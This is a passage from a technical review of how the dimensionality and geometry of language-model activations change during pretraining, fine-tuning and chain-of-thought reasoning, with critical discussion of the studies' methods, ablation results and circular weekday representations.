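The number of directions needed also varied greatly from token to token. When the researchers ranked directions by their effect on the model's predictions, eight were enough for 34% of tokens, while 39% needed more than 128. Eight were enough for most common tokens, but most rare ones needed more than 128. A fault that appears only with unusual inputs could therefore depend on directions that contribute little to the participation ratio.

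## Pythia, OLMo and Tülu: how dimension changes as language models are trained

Developers of language models usually publish only the finished weights, if they publish any. Two research organisations, EleutherAI and AI2, also released checkpoints from throughout training, so anyone can run the same texts through a model at many points during training. EleutherAI's Pythia models all learned from the same text in the same order. AI2's OLMo 2 models trained on about four trillion tokens, and its Tülu models cover the stages after pretraining.

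Li and colleagues used these releases to track the effective rank and the exponent of the eigenspectrum in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion. For each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model and recorded the last layer's activations at each text's final token. The model predicts the next token directly from these activations. They estimated that about 10,000 texts are needed, so the bias that affected small samples of Llama 3's activity matters much less here. The pattern they found also appeared with other numbers and lengths of texts, in other datasets and in earlier layers.

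### Collapse, expansion, compression

The loss fell almost steadily throughout pretraining, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. The first fall was quick and happened while the learning rate was ramping up. At step 1,000, OLMo 2 7B still produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold, before falling as the variance became concentrated on the leading axes again. Li and colleagues call the three phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". The exponent moved the opposite way, because a larger exponent means a steeper spectrum, with the variance concentrated on fewer axes.

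OLMo 2 7B may have begun another round of expansion and compression late in its training, so there may be more than three phases. A model passes through the same effective rank at least twice, once while expanding and once while compressing, so a single measurement can't show how far training has progressed.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found the same sequence in Pythia-1.4B with a quite different measurement. Across 19 checkpoints, the participation ratio dropped sharply, recovered and fell again late in training. They computed it in the later half of the layers, using 96 long documents (books, scientific papers and government reports). Each cloud had one point per token in a single document, instead of one point per text. They left out the first 16 tokens and any token whose vector was more than eight times the typical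 length, so the huge activations described for Llama 3 can't explain the result. The agreement between the two measurements is the best evidence that the phases don't depend on one group's choice of token, layer or formula.

Song and colleagues also measured how far a document's average activation lies from the averages of other documents, relative to the spread within the document. Between steps 256 and 512, Pythia-1.4B's later layers moved into the region occupied by finished models on a chart of the two measures. They interpret this as a phase transition, an abrupt change like freezing. But EleutherAI released no checkpoint between those two steps, so the change could have been gradual over the 256 steps.

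The untrained network at step 0 lay in that region too, but its activity moved differently from layer to layer. In untrained networks, about 29% of the movement at one layer carried over to the next, compared with almost none in trained networks. An auditor who measured only dimension and separation could therefore mistake an untrained network for a trained one.

### What the model learns in each phase

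To see what a model learns as its effective rank changes, Li and colleagues compared its predictions with those of a simple lookup method. For each position in a text, the lookup finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data, then predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, about 72% of these runs were four tokens or shorter, so agreement with the lookup mostly measures how well the model has learned short word sequences. In the Pythia models, agreement rose during the expansion and peaked near its end, then levelled off or fell slightly.

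Accuracy on TriviaQA itself rose suddenly at about the time this agreement stopped growing, so most of the improvement came during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. In the published version, Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA requires the model to combine information across a longer stretch of text than SciQ does. Another possible explanation is that trivia answers are often names that rarely appear in the training text, so the model learns them late. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing models on questions that are long but have common answers.

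Other evidence supports the idea that models learn common words first. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used regression to predict the probabilities that models give to words. The influence of a word's overall frequency rose sharply from near zero at the start of training. When it peaked, the models' output depended mostly on how common each word was, and the regressions explained 86 to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities.

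The statistical link between dimension and skill is weaker than it looks. In Pythia models with at least a billion weights, SciQ accuracy and effective rank had correlations between −0.64 and −0.89 across checkpoints. The p-values are very small, but they were calculated as if about 20 checkpoints from a single run were independent observations, when neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical. Almost anything that drifts in one direction during training will also correlate with accuracy. During the expansion, accuracy and effective rank both rose, so the sign of the relationship depends on which checkpoints a researcher includes.

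Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are "primarily correlational". To show that compression helps a model answer factual questions, someone would have to prevent the compression during training, keep the text the same, and check whether the skill still appears. *Logic Before Language* (2026) instead changed the text, training models on formal logical derivations before ordinary language. These models went through a similar expansion and compression, with timing and size that varied between layers, but ended with a much lower effective rank than models without the logic training. This shows that the training data can alter the amount of compression, but it doesn't show what the compression does, because the models may also have learned something useful from the derivations.

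### A model small enough to solve

To explain why the effective rank rises and then falls, Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a toy model that keeps only the last step of a language model. Let F be a matrix with one row per text, holding the activations from which the model predicts the next token, and let W be a matrix with one column per token in the vocabulary. The product FW gives each token a score for each text, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

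Let A be the matrix of errors. For the correct token, the error is the predicted probability minus 1, and for every other token it is the predicted probability. If a model gives the correct word "mat" a probability of 0.2, the error is −0.8. Gradient descent with learning rate η then changes the two matrices at these rates:

change in F = −η A Wᵀ

change in W = −η Fᵀ A

An error of −0.8 pulls the text's row in F and the column for "mat" in W towards each other. At the start of training, every token has about the same tiny probability, so each occurrence of a token in the data produces an error close to −1. A token that occurs a thousand times as often as another therefore pulls about a thousand times as hard in total, so the model learns the common tokens first.

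The equations also strengthen directions that are already strong. The change in F along a direction is proportional to the strength of W there, and the change in W is proportional to the strength of F. If the two matrices start out matched, they stay matched, and the strength σ along each direction changes as

dσ/dt = gσ

where g depends on the errors that remain. For the same g, a direction twice as strong grows twice as fast.

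In the simulation, the common tokens separated first, and the main directions of F and W lined up. The activity then expanded along its available directions as predictions of common tokens became more confident. Rare tokens separated last. The model had fewer axes than tokens, and none was free for the rare ones, so it packed them into directions already in use, and the strongest direction grew fastest.

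This kind of compression need not discard information. Suppose the variances on two axes go from 4 and 1 to 9 and 4, and then to 36 and 9. The effective rank rises from 1.65 to 1.85 and then falls back to 1.65, although both variances grow throughout. Effective rank can therefore fall simply because variance grew faster on one axis than on another.

Li and colleagues then removed the conditions for compression one at a time. When all tokens were equally common, or when the model had three axes for four tokens rather than fewer, the effective rank kept rising after the early stage, with no compression. Language models train on cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Replacing it with squared error also removed the compression, and when token frequencies were skewed, the model then learned only the most common tokens.

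Real language models meet all three conditions. Word frequencies are highly skewed, the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, compared with 2,048 units in Pythia-1.4B, and training uses cross-entropy. But the evidence that these conditions are necessary comes from controls in the toy model, where activations depend linearly on the input and learning from one text never changes the prediction for another. Nobody has removed the same conditions from a full-sized language model to check whether its compression disappears too.

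### Removing the leading directions

Li and colleagues tested whether the strongest directions hold most of what a model has learned, as one might infer from the toy model. They edited the activations of trained models, either removing the leading 10 or 50 principal directions or keeping only those directions. They then measured accuracy on SciQ, where each question has four options and guessing gives about 25%.

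| Model | Unedited | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 22.5% | 31.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 86.6% | 23.2% | 32.4% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4% | 21.9% | 31.7% | 88.0% | 87.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% | 89.3% | 90.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 95.3% | 19.9% | 32.6% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% | 96.6% | 97.0% |

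Every model did worse than guessing with only the top ten directions, while removing those ten changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Li and colleagues conclude on their project page that the weaker directions hold critical information and that the dominant ones are "expendable for many tasks".

The published table supports this for one task. It also compares keeping ten directions with keeping about two thousand. A fairer comparison would keep ten randomly chosen directions, or the ten weakest, and these might do no better than the top ten. Multiple-choice questions may also hide some of the damage from removing directions. If a leading direction mostly makes common words more likely in every context, removing it shifts the scores of the four options by similar amounts and leaves their order unchanged, but could still make the model's ordinary writing worse.

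Even so, the result is a serious problem for the practice of keeping only the leading components. This practice works in the cursor experiments of Sadtler and colleagues because their decoder uses only ten factors, so nothing outside them can move the cursor. But a language model's output weights act on every direction. Suppose one direction has a standard deviation of 10 and an output weight of 0.01, and another has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an output weight of 100. The second has a ten-thousandth of the variance but a hundred times the effect on the output. An auditor who reduces the activations to 50 components before looking for a fault could therefore discard the fault as noise.

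Li and colleagues take the ablation as support for measures such as effective rank, which use the whole spectrum. But it also shows a weakness of these measures, because they weight each direction by its variance. Effective rank can therefore change a lot without any change in what the model can do. For example, if the variances fall as 1/i across 2,048 axes, removing the top ten axes raises the effective rank from about 280 to about 770. That nearly threefold increase is as large as the one over the whole expansion phase, yet removing the top ten axes barely affected the SciQ scores of any model in the table.

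### After pretraining

AI2 built Tülu 3.1 8B from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, rose again during direct preference optimisation, and fell steadily during reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

They attribute the rise in dimension during preference training to its loss function. The function has the same form as a contrastive loss, which trains a network to score a good example above bad ones, except that preference training uses only one bad example each time. Contrastive training of image models also raises dimension, since the network has to keep examples apart. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a similarity between formulas, not an experiment on Tülu.

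The researchers tested whether a higher effective rank goes with poorer results on unfamiliar data after supervised fine-tuning. They took OLMo 2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations. With longer pretraining, the fine-tuned models predicted new Anthropic-HH conversations better, but their loss on a different dataset, AlpacaFarm, levelled off or rose slightly. A language model then compared these models' answers with those of versions fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm. The Anthropic-HH versions' win rate fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining grew longer.

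Li and colleagues conclude that models with more pretraining are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. The effective rank of the starting checkpoints also rose with pretraining, but other properties of the models changed over those trillions of tokens too, so the experiment is better evidence for an effect of pretraining length than for an effect of dimension.

The effect of reinforcement learning showed up in repeated attempts at the same problem. Researchers call the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k attempts pass@k. If a model produces N answers to a problem and c are correct, the estimated chance of at least one success among k of them is

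1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k things from n. Li and colleagues generated 512 answers to each problem in a set from American mathematics competitions. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model beat its predecessor at pass@16 but lost to it at pass@256. Checkpoints from earlier in the reinforcement learning also beat it at pass@256.

For example, suppose that a model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts. Its pass@16 is about 28% and its pass@256 about 99%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem on half of its attempts and never solves the second, so it scores about 50% on both measures. The new model is much more reliable on the first problem, but it can no longer solve the second, which the earlier model almost always solved within 256 attempts.

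Li and colleagues say that the lower effective rank helps explain this loss of variety, but the two measurements concern different kinds of variety. According to the published version, all the effective ranks come from web texts, with one point per text, whereas pass@256 depends on how much a model's answers to a single problem differ. All attempts at a problem start from the same prompt and activations, and diverge only when the model samples different tokens.

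Answers can become less varied without any change in effective rank. For example, doubling all the output weights leaves the activations in the layer before them unchanged but doubles the differences between token scores, so a choice with odds of 9 to 1 becomes one with odds of 81 to 1. Reinforcement learning may lower the rank and make answers less varied without either change causing the other. To find out, researchers could measure the activations across many attempts at the same problem, or restore the lost dimensions and repeat the test.

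### Anisotropy during training

Researchers who study language models often describe the same geometry with the word "anisotropy", which means that the variance is concentrated along some directions. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, show that one popular score for the opposite property, isotropy, is the participation ratio on a different scale:

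score = (PR − 1) / (d − 1)

where d is the number of units. In a layer of 1,024 units, a score of 0.048 and a participation ratio of 50 are the same result, so work on anisotropy belongs with the dimension measurements.

Anisotropy doesn't always appear to follow the three phases. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) reports that it grows during training and then levels off in all internal layers, while intrinsic dimension rises sharply and later declines. Neither curve has the early collapse found by Li and colleagues. The results may differ partly because the studies use different measures. Suppose anisotropy is the largest axis's share of the variance, and the shares change from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on three axes to 0.5 on one axis and 0.01 on each of 50 others. Anisotropy rises, but so does the effective rank, from about 3 to about 14. Intrinsic dimension can also rise while the cloud stretches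 along a few straight axes. It's also possible that the 2023 study's first checkpoints came after the collapse.

Bernas and colleagues investigated token frequency as a possible cause. They tracked each token's stored vector across checkpoints, excluding the earliest part of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of more common tokens tended to stay closer to their average positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. The correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1 in two EuroBERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words and whose developers balanced the data across languages. These weaker correlations are roughly what we would expect if skewed frequencies drive the effect, although the training task also differs.

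Bernas and colleagues also measured whether gradients are larger in the directions in which activations already vary most. In OLMo-1B's middle layer, the squared gradient per direction was about 59 times as large in those directions as in a matched set of others during the first 30% of training, and about 22 times as large during the last 30%. They interpret this as evidence that early gradients establish the anisotropy and later updates preserve it.

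Part of the result follows from how gradients work. The gradient of a layer's weights is a sum of errors, each multiplied by the incoming activations. Even if the errors were unrelated to the activations, the squared gradient along a direction would be proportional to the variance of the activations in that direction. A large ratio is therefore expected whenever activations vary more in some directions than in others, whether or not they lie on a curved manifold. The result also agrees with the feedback in the toy model, where strong directions grow faster. The later weakening is harder to interpret, because the researchers fixed the directions early in training and the important ones may have changed since.

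The same study provides evidence of late compression in Pythia-410M. It measured activations in the model's feed-forward blocks after re-expressing them using a smaller set of learned directions.

| Layer | Effective rank, steps 10,000–22,000 | Effective rank, steps 126,000–138,000 | TwoNN, steps 10,000–22,000 | TwoNN, steps 126,000–138,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 141.5 | 128.0 | 52.2 | 44.9 |
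| Middle | 261.4 | 204.4 | 76.5 | 68.0 |
| Last | 4.4 | 2.2 | 16.1 | 11.6 |

All six numbers fall. Bernas and colleagues describe intrinsic dimension as far below effective rank throughout, but in the last layer it is several times higher. Intrinsic dimension can't exceed the exact number of axes that contain the activity. It can exceed effective rank, which gives less weight to axes with less variance, when one axis holds most of the variance and many weak ones hold the rest.

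A build-up of anisotropy can also mislead researchers who are studying something else. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tracked the multilingual BLOOM models through training to find when they start to represent different languages in a shared way. Two similarity measures, CKA and ANC, were already high in the middle layers at the earliest checkpoints, even in the smallest model, which never reached the threshold for sharing on another measure. The study attributes this to anisotropy, not to shared meaning. A developer who relied on those two measures could conclude that a model represents languages in a shared way before it does.

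### From language to time series

If the phases depend on cross-entropy and a shortage of axes, they should change when both conditions change. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* partly tests this by training Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast time series, starting from either its language-trained weights or random ones. The model had 1,024 units per layer and chose among 1,024 ranges of values, so it did not have the toy model's shortage of axes. The loss was the error in predicted quantiles, such as the median, rather than cross-entropy.

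The average effective rank across layers fell from about 440 at the random starting weights to about 10 within 500 steps. The study reports that some directions then expanded again, and it matches the fall and the expansion to the first two phases described by Li and colleagues. This agrees with the toy model's controls, in which the early stage and the expansion still occurred without a shortage of axes.

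The language-trained model is harder to fit into the scheme. On time series, its average effective rank fell from about 50 to about 27, with no early collapse. The early and late layers lost dimensions, while roughly layers 8 to 17 gained them. Much of the network therefore compressed without the conditions that the toy model requires. The cause may be different, though, because this network started with structure left over from language, much of it useless for forecasting, whereas the toy model starts from nearly uniform predictions.

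Li and colleagues measured the last layer at the final token, whereas this study averaged over all 28 layers and used every position except the first. If it had measured only the last layer, it would have missed the growth in the middle of the network.

The language-trained network learned faster and reached a lower forecasting error. By the study's estimate, the randomly initialised network needed 6.8 times as many training steps to match it. Yet the language-trained network's activity was more spread out. When the researchers fed both networks a sine wave, two principal components held 72 to 73% of the variance in the randomly initialised network, but only 25 to 41% in the language-trained one. A sine wave has a single phase that advances at a constant rate, so two axes are enough to draw its cycle as a circle. The language-trained network therefore used more axes than the signal needed.

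## Language models solving problems: the dimension of activity from token to token

Language models do better on hard problems when they use chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers can follow a model's activations from token to token as it writes a solution, much as neuroscientists follow activity in a monkey's motor cortex during a reach. Three studies from 2026 give dimensions for this kind of activity: about 20 to 25 in one, often fewer than ten in another, and about ten in the third. These figures are not directly comparable because they describe different sets of points.

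### How far the comparison with a reach goes

A monkey's reach and a language model's written solution both progress from a beginning to an end. Researchers can align many reaches or many solutions at a matching event, for example the moment the hand starts to move or the token just before an intermediate result.

Cortical activity takes time to move from one pattern to another and passes through the patterns in between, whereas a model's activity jumps from token to token. Any smoothness along the model's path therefore has to come from the text or from how the model represents it. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) suggests that structure spanning about three words comes from the text, because people plan a few words ahead and models learn the resulting continuity.

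The feedback differs even more. In the cortex, activity at one moment directly drives activity at the next through the connections between neurons. In a language model, the last layer's activation influences the rest of the solution only through the token it produces. Attention heads can also fetch information that the lower layers computed at earlier tokens, so the model, unlike a monkey making a reach, in effect rereads the problem and its own writing at every step.

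Layers can't be treated as time steps either, because the model goes through all of them again for each new token. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) follows each word from layer to layer and measures how sharply its path turns. That path has the same number of steps for every word, while the number of steps in a path across tokens varies with the length of the text.

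### Straight paths and predictable text

Curvature measures how much the path of activations bends over three successive tokens. If xₖ is the activation at token k, the step to the next token is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the curvature is the angle between vₖ and vₖ₊₁. A straight path has an angle of 0°. Unrelated points give 120° rather than 90° because the middle point is the end of one step and the start of the next. If the points have variance σ² around their mean, the dot product of the two steps averages −σ² and each step's squared length averages 2σ², so the cosine is −½.

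Hosseini and Fedorenko found in 2023 that curvature is near chance in a language model's early layers and lowest in its middle layers. In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) tested whether this straightening affects predictions. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, next-token predictions were more uncertain when the path of activity bent more sharply over the preceding tokens. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature explained at most about 2% of the variation. This correlation appeared about 0.7% of the way through Pythia's training, when the paths in the early and middle layers became much straighter.

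Straightening seems to reflect how predictable a text is more than whether the model is solving a problem. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 27B straightened ordinary passages most in layers 15 to 25, and shuffled ones much less. They also gave it random walks on a hidden grid whose 36 squares had common words as names. After a long walk, the model predicted neighbouring squares better, and its path over seven tokens was straighter and had a lower participation ratio. (Seven points span at most six dimensions, so these ratios say nothing about whole solutions.)

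In question-and-answer tasks, as the model saw more examples, the path became straighter over the fixed formatting between question and answer, but not consistently over the answers. With riddles, the path over the answer became less straight after eight examples.

### Twenty dimensions or ten

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compares Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics, law, science and programming. It reports an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 across domains and model sizes, although its detailed results range from 15 to 25. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen series, and often finds an intrinsic dimension below ten.

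| | Anderson | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8 and 70 billion weights | 0.5 to 72 billion weights |
| Problems | Mathematics, law, science, code | The "Other" questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
| Layer | Last | Last |
| Points in one cloud | One per problem | One per token of a single response |
| Tokens | Last token of the prompt | Every token the model wrote |
| Estimator | Levina–Bickel, 10 neighbours | TLE, 20 neighbours |
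| Summary | Median over points | Mean over points, then over responses |

The most important difference is that Anderson's cloud is made up of activations from before the model has written anything, so it doesn't describe a path of reasoning. The last token of the prompt is always the same, a marker that opens the model's turn, so the cloud shows how problems differ just as the model is about to begin. In a reaching experiment, the equivalent would be recording the cortex at the "go" signal for thousands of different reaches, while Ma and colleagues follow one reach at a time.

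Both studies used the last layer, so the choice of layer can't explain the gap. The estimator probably explains only a little of it. Levina–Bickel extends the idea behind TwoNN to more neighbours. It averages the logarithms of the ratios between the distance to the k-th neighbour and the distances to the nearer ones, then takes the inverse. With ten neighbours and ideal data, its median estimate is only about 4% too high. TLE also uses the distances between neighbours, to extract more information from small samples.

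These estimators can disagree by more on real data, and the models and questions differ too. Running both estimators on both kinds of cloud from one model could show how much the choice of estimator and the choice of cloud each matter. Even then, 20 dimensions is well above the limit of roughly ten that Fadanni and colleagues set for neighbour-based methods.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) pools up to 30 tokens from each of 50 mathematics questions. The resulting point cloud mixes differences between questions with movement along each solution, so its dimension isn't comparable with either earlier figure.

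### What narrow prompts and short paths can produce

When each problem contributes one point, the number of problems limits the measurable dimension, just as neural task complexity does in a reaching experiment. Anderson also counted the straight axes needed to capture 95% of the variance across problems, and the counts clearly show this limit.

| Domain | Problems | Axes, 8B model | Axes, 70B model |
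|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 | 501 |
| Law | 5,000 | 501 | 274 |
| Science | 500 | 237 | 235 |
| Code | 164 | 115 | 92 |

The count can't exceed 163 for code or 499 for science, however the models represent the problems. The repeated value of 501 looks like a software limit. A program that computed only 500 axes and never reached 95% could easily return 501. If that happened, the true counts could be anything above 500, and the data don't support Anderson's conclusion that a larger model leaves the geometry of mathematical reasoning unchanged.

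Ma and colleagues divided their questions into thirteen types and added one type at a time. The dimension rose as they added types, faster in some models than in others. They probably pooled the responses for this analysis, because a dimension averaged over single responses would not necessarily rise. Either way, the measured dimension depends partly on which questions the researchers chose.

The other simple explanation, smoothness, accounted for much of the low dimension in the reaching data but works less well here, at least for straight axes. Anderson found that the cosine between successive steps was about −0.4 in every domain and at both sizes, and interpreted this as a "universal oscillatory signature" of transformers. But unrelated points give −0.5. If the similarity between activations is multiplied by a constant c with each token, the expected cosine is −(1 − c)/2, so −0.4 corresponds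 to c = 0.2. Last-layer activations are therefore only weakly similar from one token to the next, and a 512-token response could have a participation ratio of up to about 470.

Neighbour-based estimates can be low for a different reason. In a random walk through a space with very many dimensions, the distance from a point grows as the square root of the number of steps. The number of points within a distance r therefore grows as r², as it does on a plane. With 20 neighbours, Levina–Bickel gives about 2.4 for such a walk, even though each step goes in a new direction. A path that mixes slow drift with jumps could give a value between 2 and the much higher estimate for unrelated points. The result of "fewer than ten" might therefore have nothing to do with reasoning.

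A suitable control would be a simulated path that matches the real one in length and in the similarity between tokens at every separation. Ma and colleagues instead shuffled the order of the points in each path and report that the compact structure disappeared. But TLE depends only on the distances between points, so shuffling their order can't change it. Shuffling the words and rerunning the model would be a different and more useful test. Ma and colleagues also tried shorter paths and weakly structured prompts, but give no numbers for any of these controls. Anderson's estimate doesn't use a path, so it can't resolve the question either.

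Comparisons of dimension across problems also need to be corrected for solution length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) studied six models trained to reason and matched models without that training, recording activity at every tenth token in five layers. Harder programming problems produced longer solutions. In the reasoning models, the number of axes needed for 90% of the variance had a median correlation of 0.65 with difficulty, which fell to 0.18 after adjustment for length. For the TwoNN estimate of dimension, the correlation went from −0.41 to 0.03. Solution length therefore accounted for most of the apparent link between dimension and difficulty.

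The directness of the path, which is the distance between its ends divided by its total length, gave a different result. A random walk of N steps has a directness of about 1/√N, so longer solutions look less direct even if nothing else changes. Adjusting for length changed the correlation between directness and difficulty from −0.73 to +0.41 in the reasoning models, while the adjusted correlation was near zero in the matched models. This difference between the models was much smaller in mathematics and almost absent in logic problems, and it also depended on the form of the adjustment.

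To show that a low dimension comes from the reasoning, researchers would have to keep the text the same and change what the model does with it. For example, a model could solve a problem in one run and copy out the same solution in another. Both runs would produce the same tokens, so a lower dimension while solving could not come from the wording or length of the solution. The difference should also persist across many kinds of problem. None of the three studies includes this test.

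### Separability changes while dimension stays the same

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, came closer by keeping the form of the solution fixed. They had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning solve 256 nested expressions such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)), where "xor" means exactly one side is true. The model solved the operations in a set order and wrote each result on its own line, so the researchers could compare all the solutions at the same step. On expressions with 31 operations, it got 99% of the final answers right, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately.

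At each step, they divided the activations in layer 20 into two groups, according to whether a given operation's correct result was true or false. They then computed the manifold capacity, which measures how easily a flat boundary separates the groups:

capacity = 2 / N*

Here N* is the number of dimensions a random projection must keep for the groups to stay separable. Two random groups of 128 points need about 128 dimensions, which gives a capacity of about 0.016.

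The capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote its result, then fell to near chance. It rose again, by less, when a later operation used that result. Trained linear probes did not detect most of this change, because their accuracy stayed above 90% while the model solved the next two operations. The information was still present, but a boundary in a small random projection could no longer separate it.

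The TwoNN and participation ratio estimates of dimension both stayed near ten throughout the solution, so tracking only dimension would have missed the pulses. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also finds a constant intrinsic dimension across reasoning steps. A flat dimension curve therefore doesn't mean that the model has stopped computing.

The small number of prompts can't explain the ten dimensions, because correcting for 256 inputs raises a participation ratio of 10 only to about 10.4. A lack of variety isn't an obvious explanation either, because even expressions with 15 operations and 16 constants can differ in 31 places, and activity that gave each place equal room would need more than ten dimensions. Chun, Polo and Chung propose that the model makes only the values it currently needs separable, which saves room for other information. But activity may also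 reflect the last few words more than earlier ones whether or not the model is solving anything. The copying test would help distinguish these explanations.

They did rule out one alternative, that the second rise occurs only because the model is about to write the earlier result again. The second rise remained when the model wrote asterisks in place of its working, though the earlier results were still in the text for the model to look up. In the ordinary version, attention to an earlier operation that fed directly into the current one correlated at 0.72 with that operation's capacity.

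The two pulses also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20b, and in a task where Ministral checked applicants' age, income and savings against a set of rules. In that task, the pulses persisted when the model explained its decisions in free prose. To form the groups, the researchers need a known sequence of intermediate results, which these problems have but which isn't labelled in an ordinary mathematical proof.

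### Predicting correct answers

An auditor would want a measurement that tells right answers from wrong ones on new problems. Dimension alone doesn't even rank models reliably, since Ma and colleagues found that those with lower-dimensional paths did not consistently score better on benchmarks. They therefore combined it with two other quantities:

score = log(D) × V / exp(0.1 × d)

where d is the dimension of the responses, V measures the spread of the path, and D is the intrinsic dimension of the model's stored token vectors. The resulting ranking of models had a correlation above 0.9 with the ranking on every benchmark they tried.

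Model size could explain this result, because the models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion weights and larger models generally do better. The formula for V also multiplies the spread by the number of units in the layer, so V can be higher in a wider model even if the path has the same shape and size. A comparison with a ranking by size alone would show whether the score adds any information. The score also can't identify which of a model's answers are wrong.

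Other studies compare individual solutions. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) uses activity from late steps to predict, before the model answers, whether its answer will be correct. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) finds that activity in a reasoning model changes more from token to token in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, mainly near the end, but finds little difference in a model without reasoning training. Such differences can come from the questions as well as the solutions.

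For example, suppose a model solves one question on 90% of attempts and another on 10%. A probe that only identifies the question will rank a random correct solution above a random incorrect one 90% of the time, counting ties as half, although it has learned nothing about the path. Among attempts at the same question, it does no better than chance.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, tested for this by sampling 32 solutions to each question from four models. On questions held out from training, ordinary probes lost most of their predictive power when the comparison was limited to solutions to the same question (chance is 50%).

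| Problems | Across questions | Within one question |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 68% | 55% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 66% | 51% |
| Logic puzzles (BBH) | 72% | 52% |

These are averages, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was an exception on GSM8K, with 63% across questions and 62% within them. He and colleagues then trained new probes on correct and incorrect solutions to the same question, compared at the same relative stage. These probes ranked the solutions better, and pushing activations along the probes' learned directions changed the models' answers. The path therefore holds some information about correctness beyond the question. A dimension count can miss this information completely, because two clouds of activations can have the same shape and differ only in position.

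## Days of the week as a circle: testing geometry by intervention

In several language models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a rough circle. Researchers can test whether a day's position on the circle affects a model's answers by replacing the activations and seeing how the answers change.

### Concepts as straight directions

Much research on how language models work internally starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which is that each concept has its own direction in activation space and an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts present in the text. Because any one text involves few concepts, a model can have far more directions than units, provided the directions are nearly at right angles to each other.

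If the hypothesis is right, a researcher can make a concept stronger by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation, which is called steering. To find the directions, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a large dictionary of directions D₁, D₂, …:

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

The strengths z are never negative, and training penalises having many of them above zero. Each direction, together with its strength, is a feature, which ideally responds to one recognisable concept.

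In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this test because they can vary independently, and dog breeds fail because a dog usually has only one. The two coordinates of a point on a circle pass. They are dependent, since the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1, and both are nonzero at most angles.

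### How the circles turned up

Engels and colleagues trained or borrowed sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped the directions that pointed similar ways. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the principal components. Days of the week and months formed circles in both models, and the years of the twentieth century formed one in GPT-2. The researchers picked out these shapes by eye, but their statistical test ranked the three GPT-2 groups 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000.

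To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but got only 8 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circle without being able to do weekday arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues then trained a linear probe to map the first five principal components of the activation at the weekday's token onto a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position on that circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying in the whole activation from a question about the other day. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

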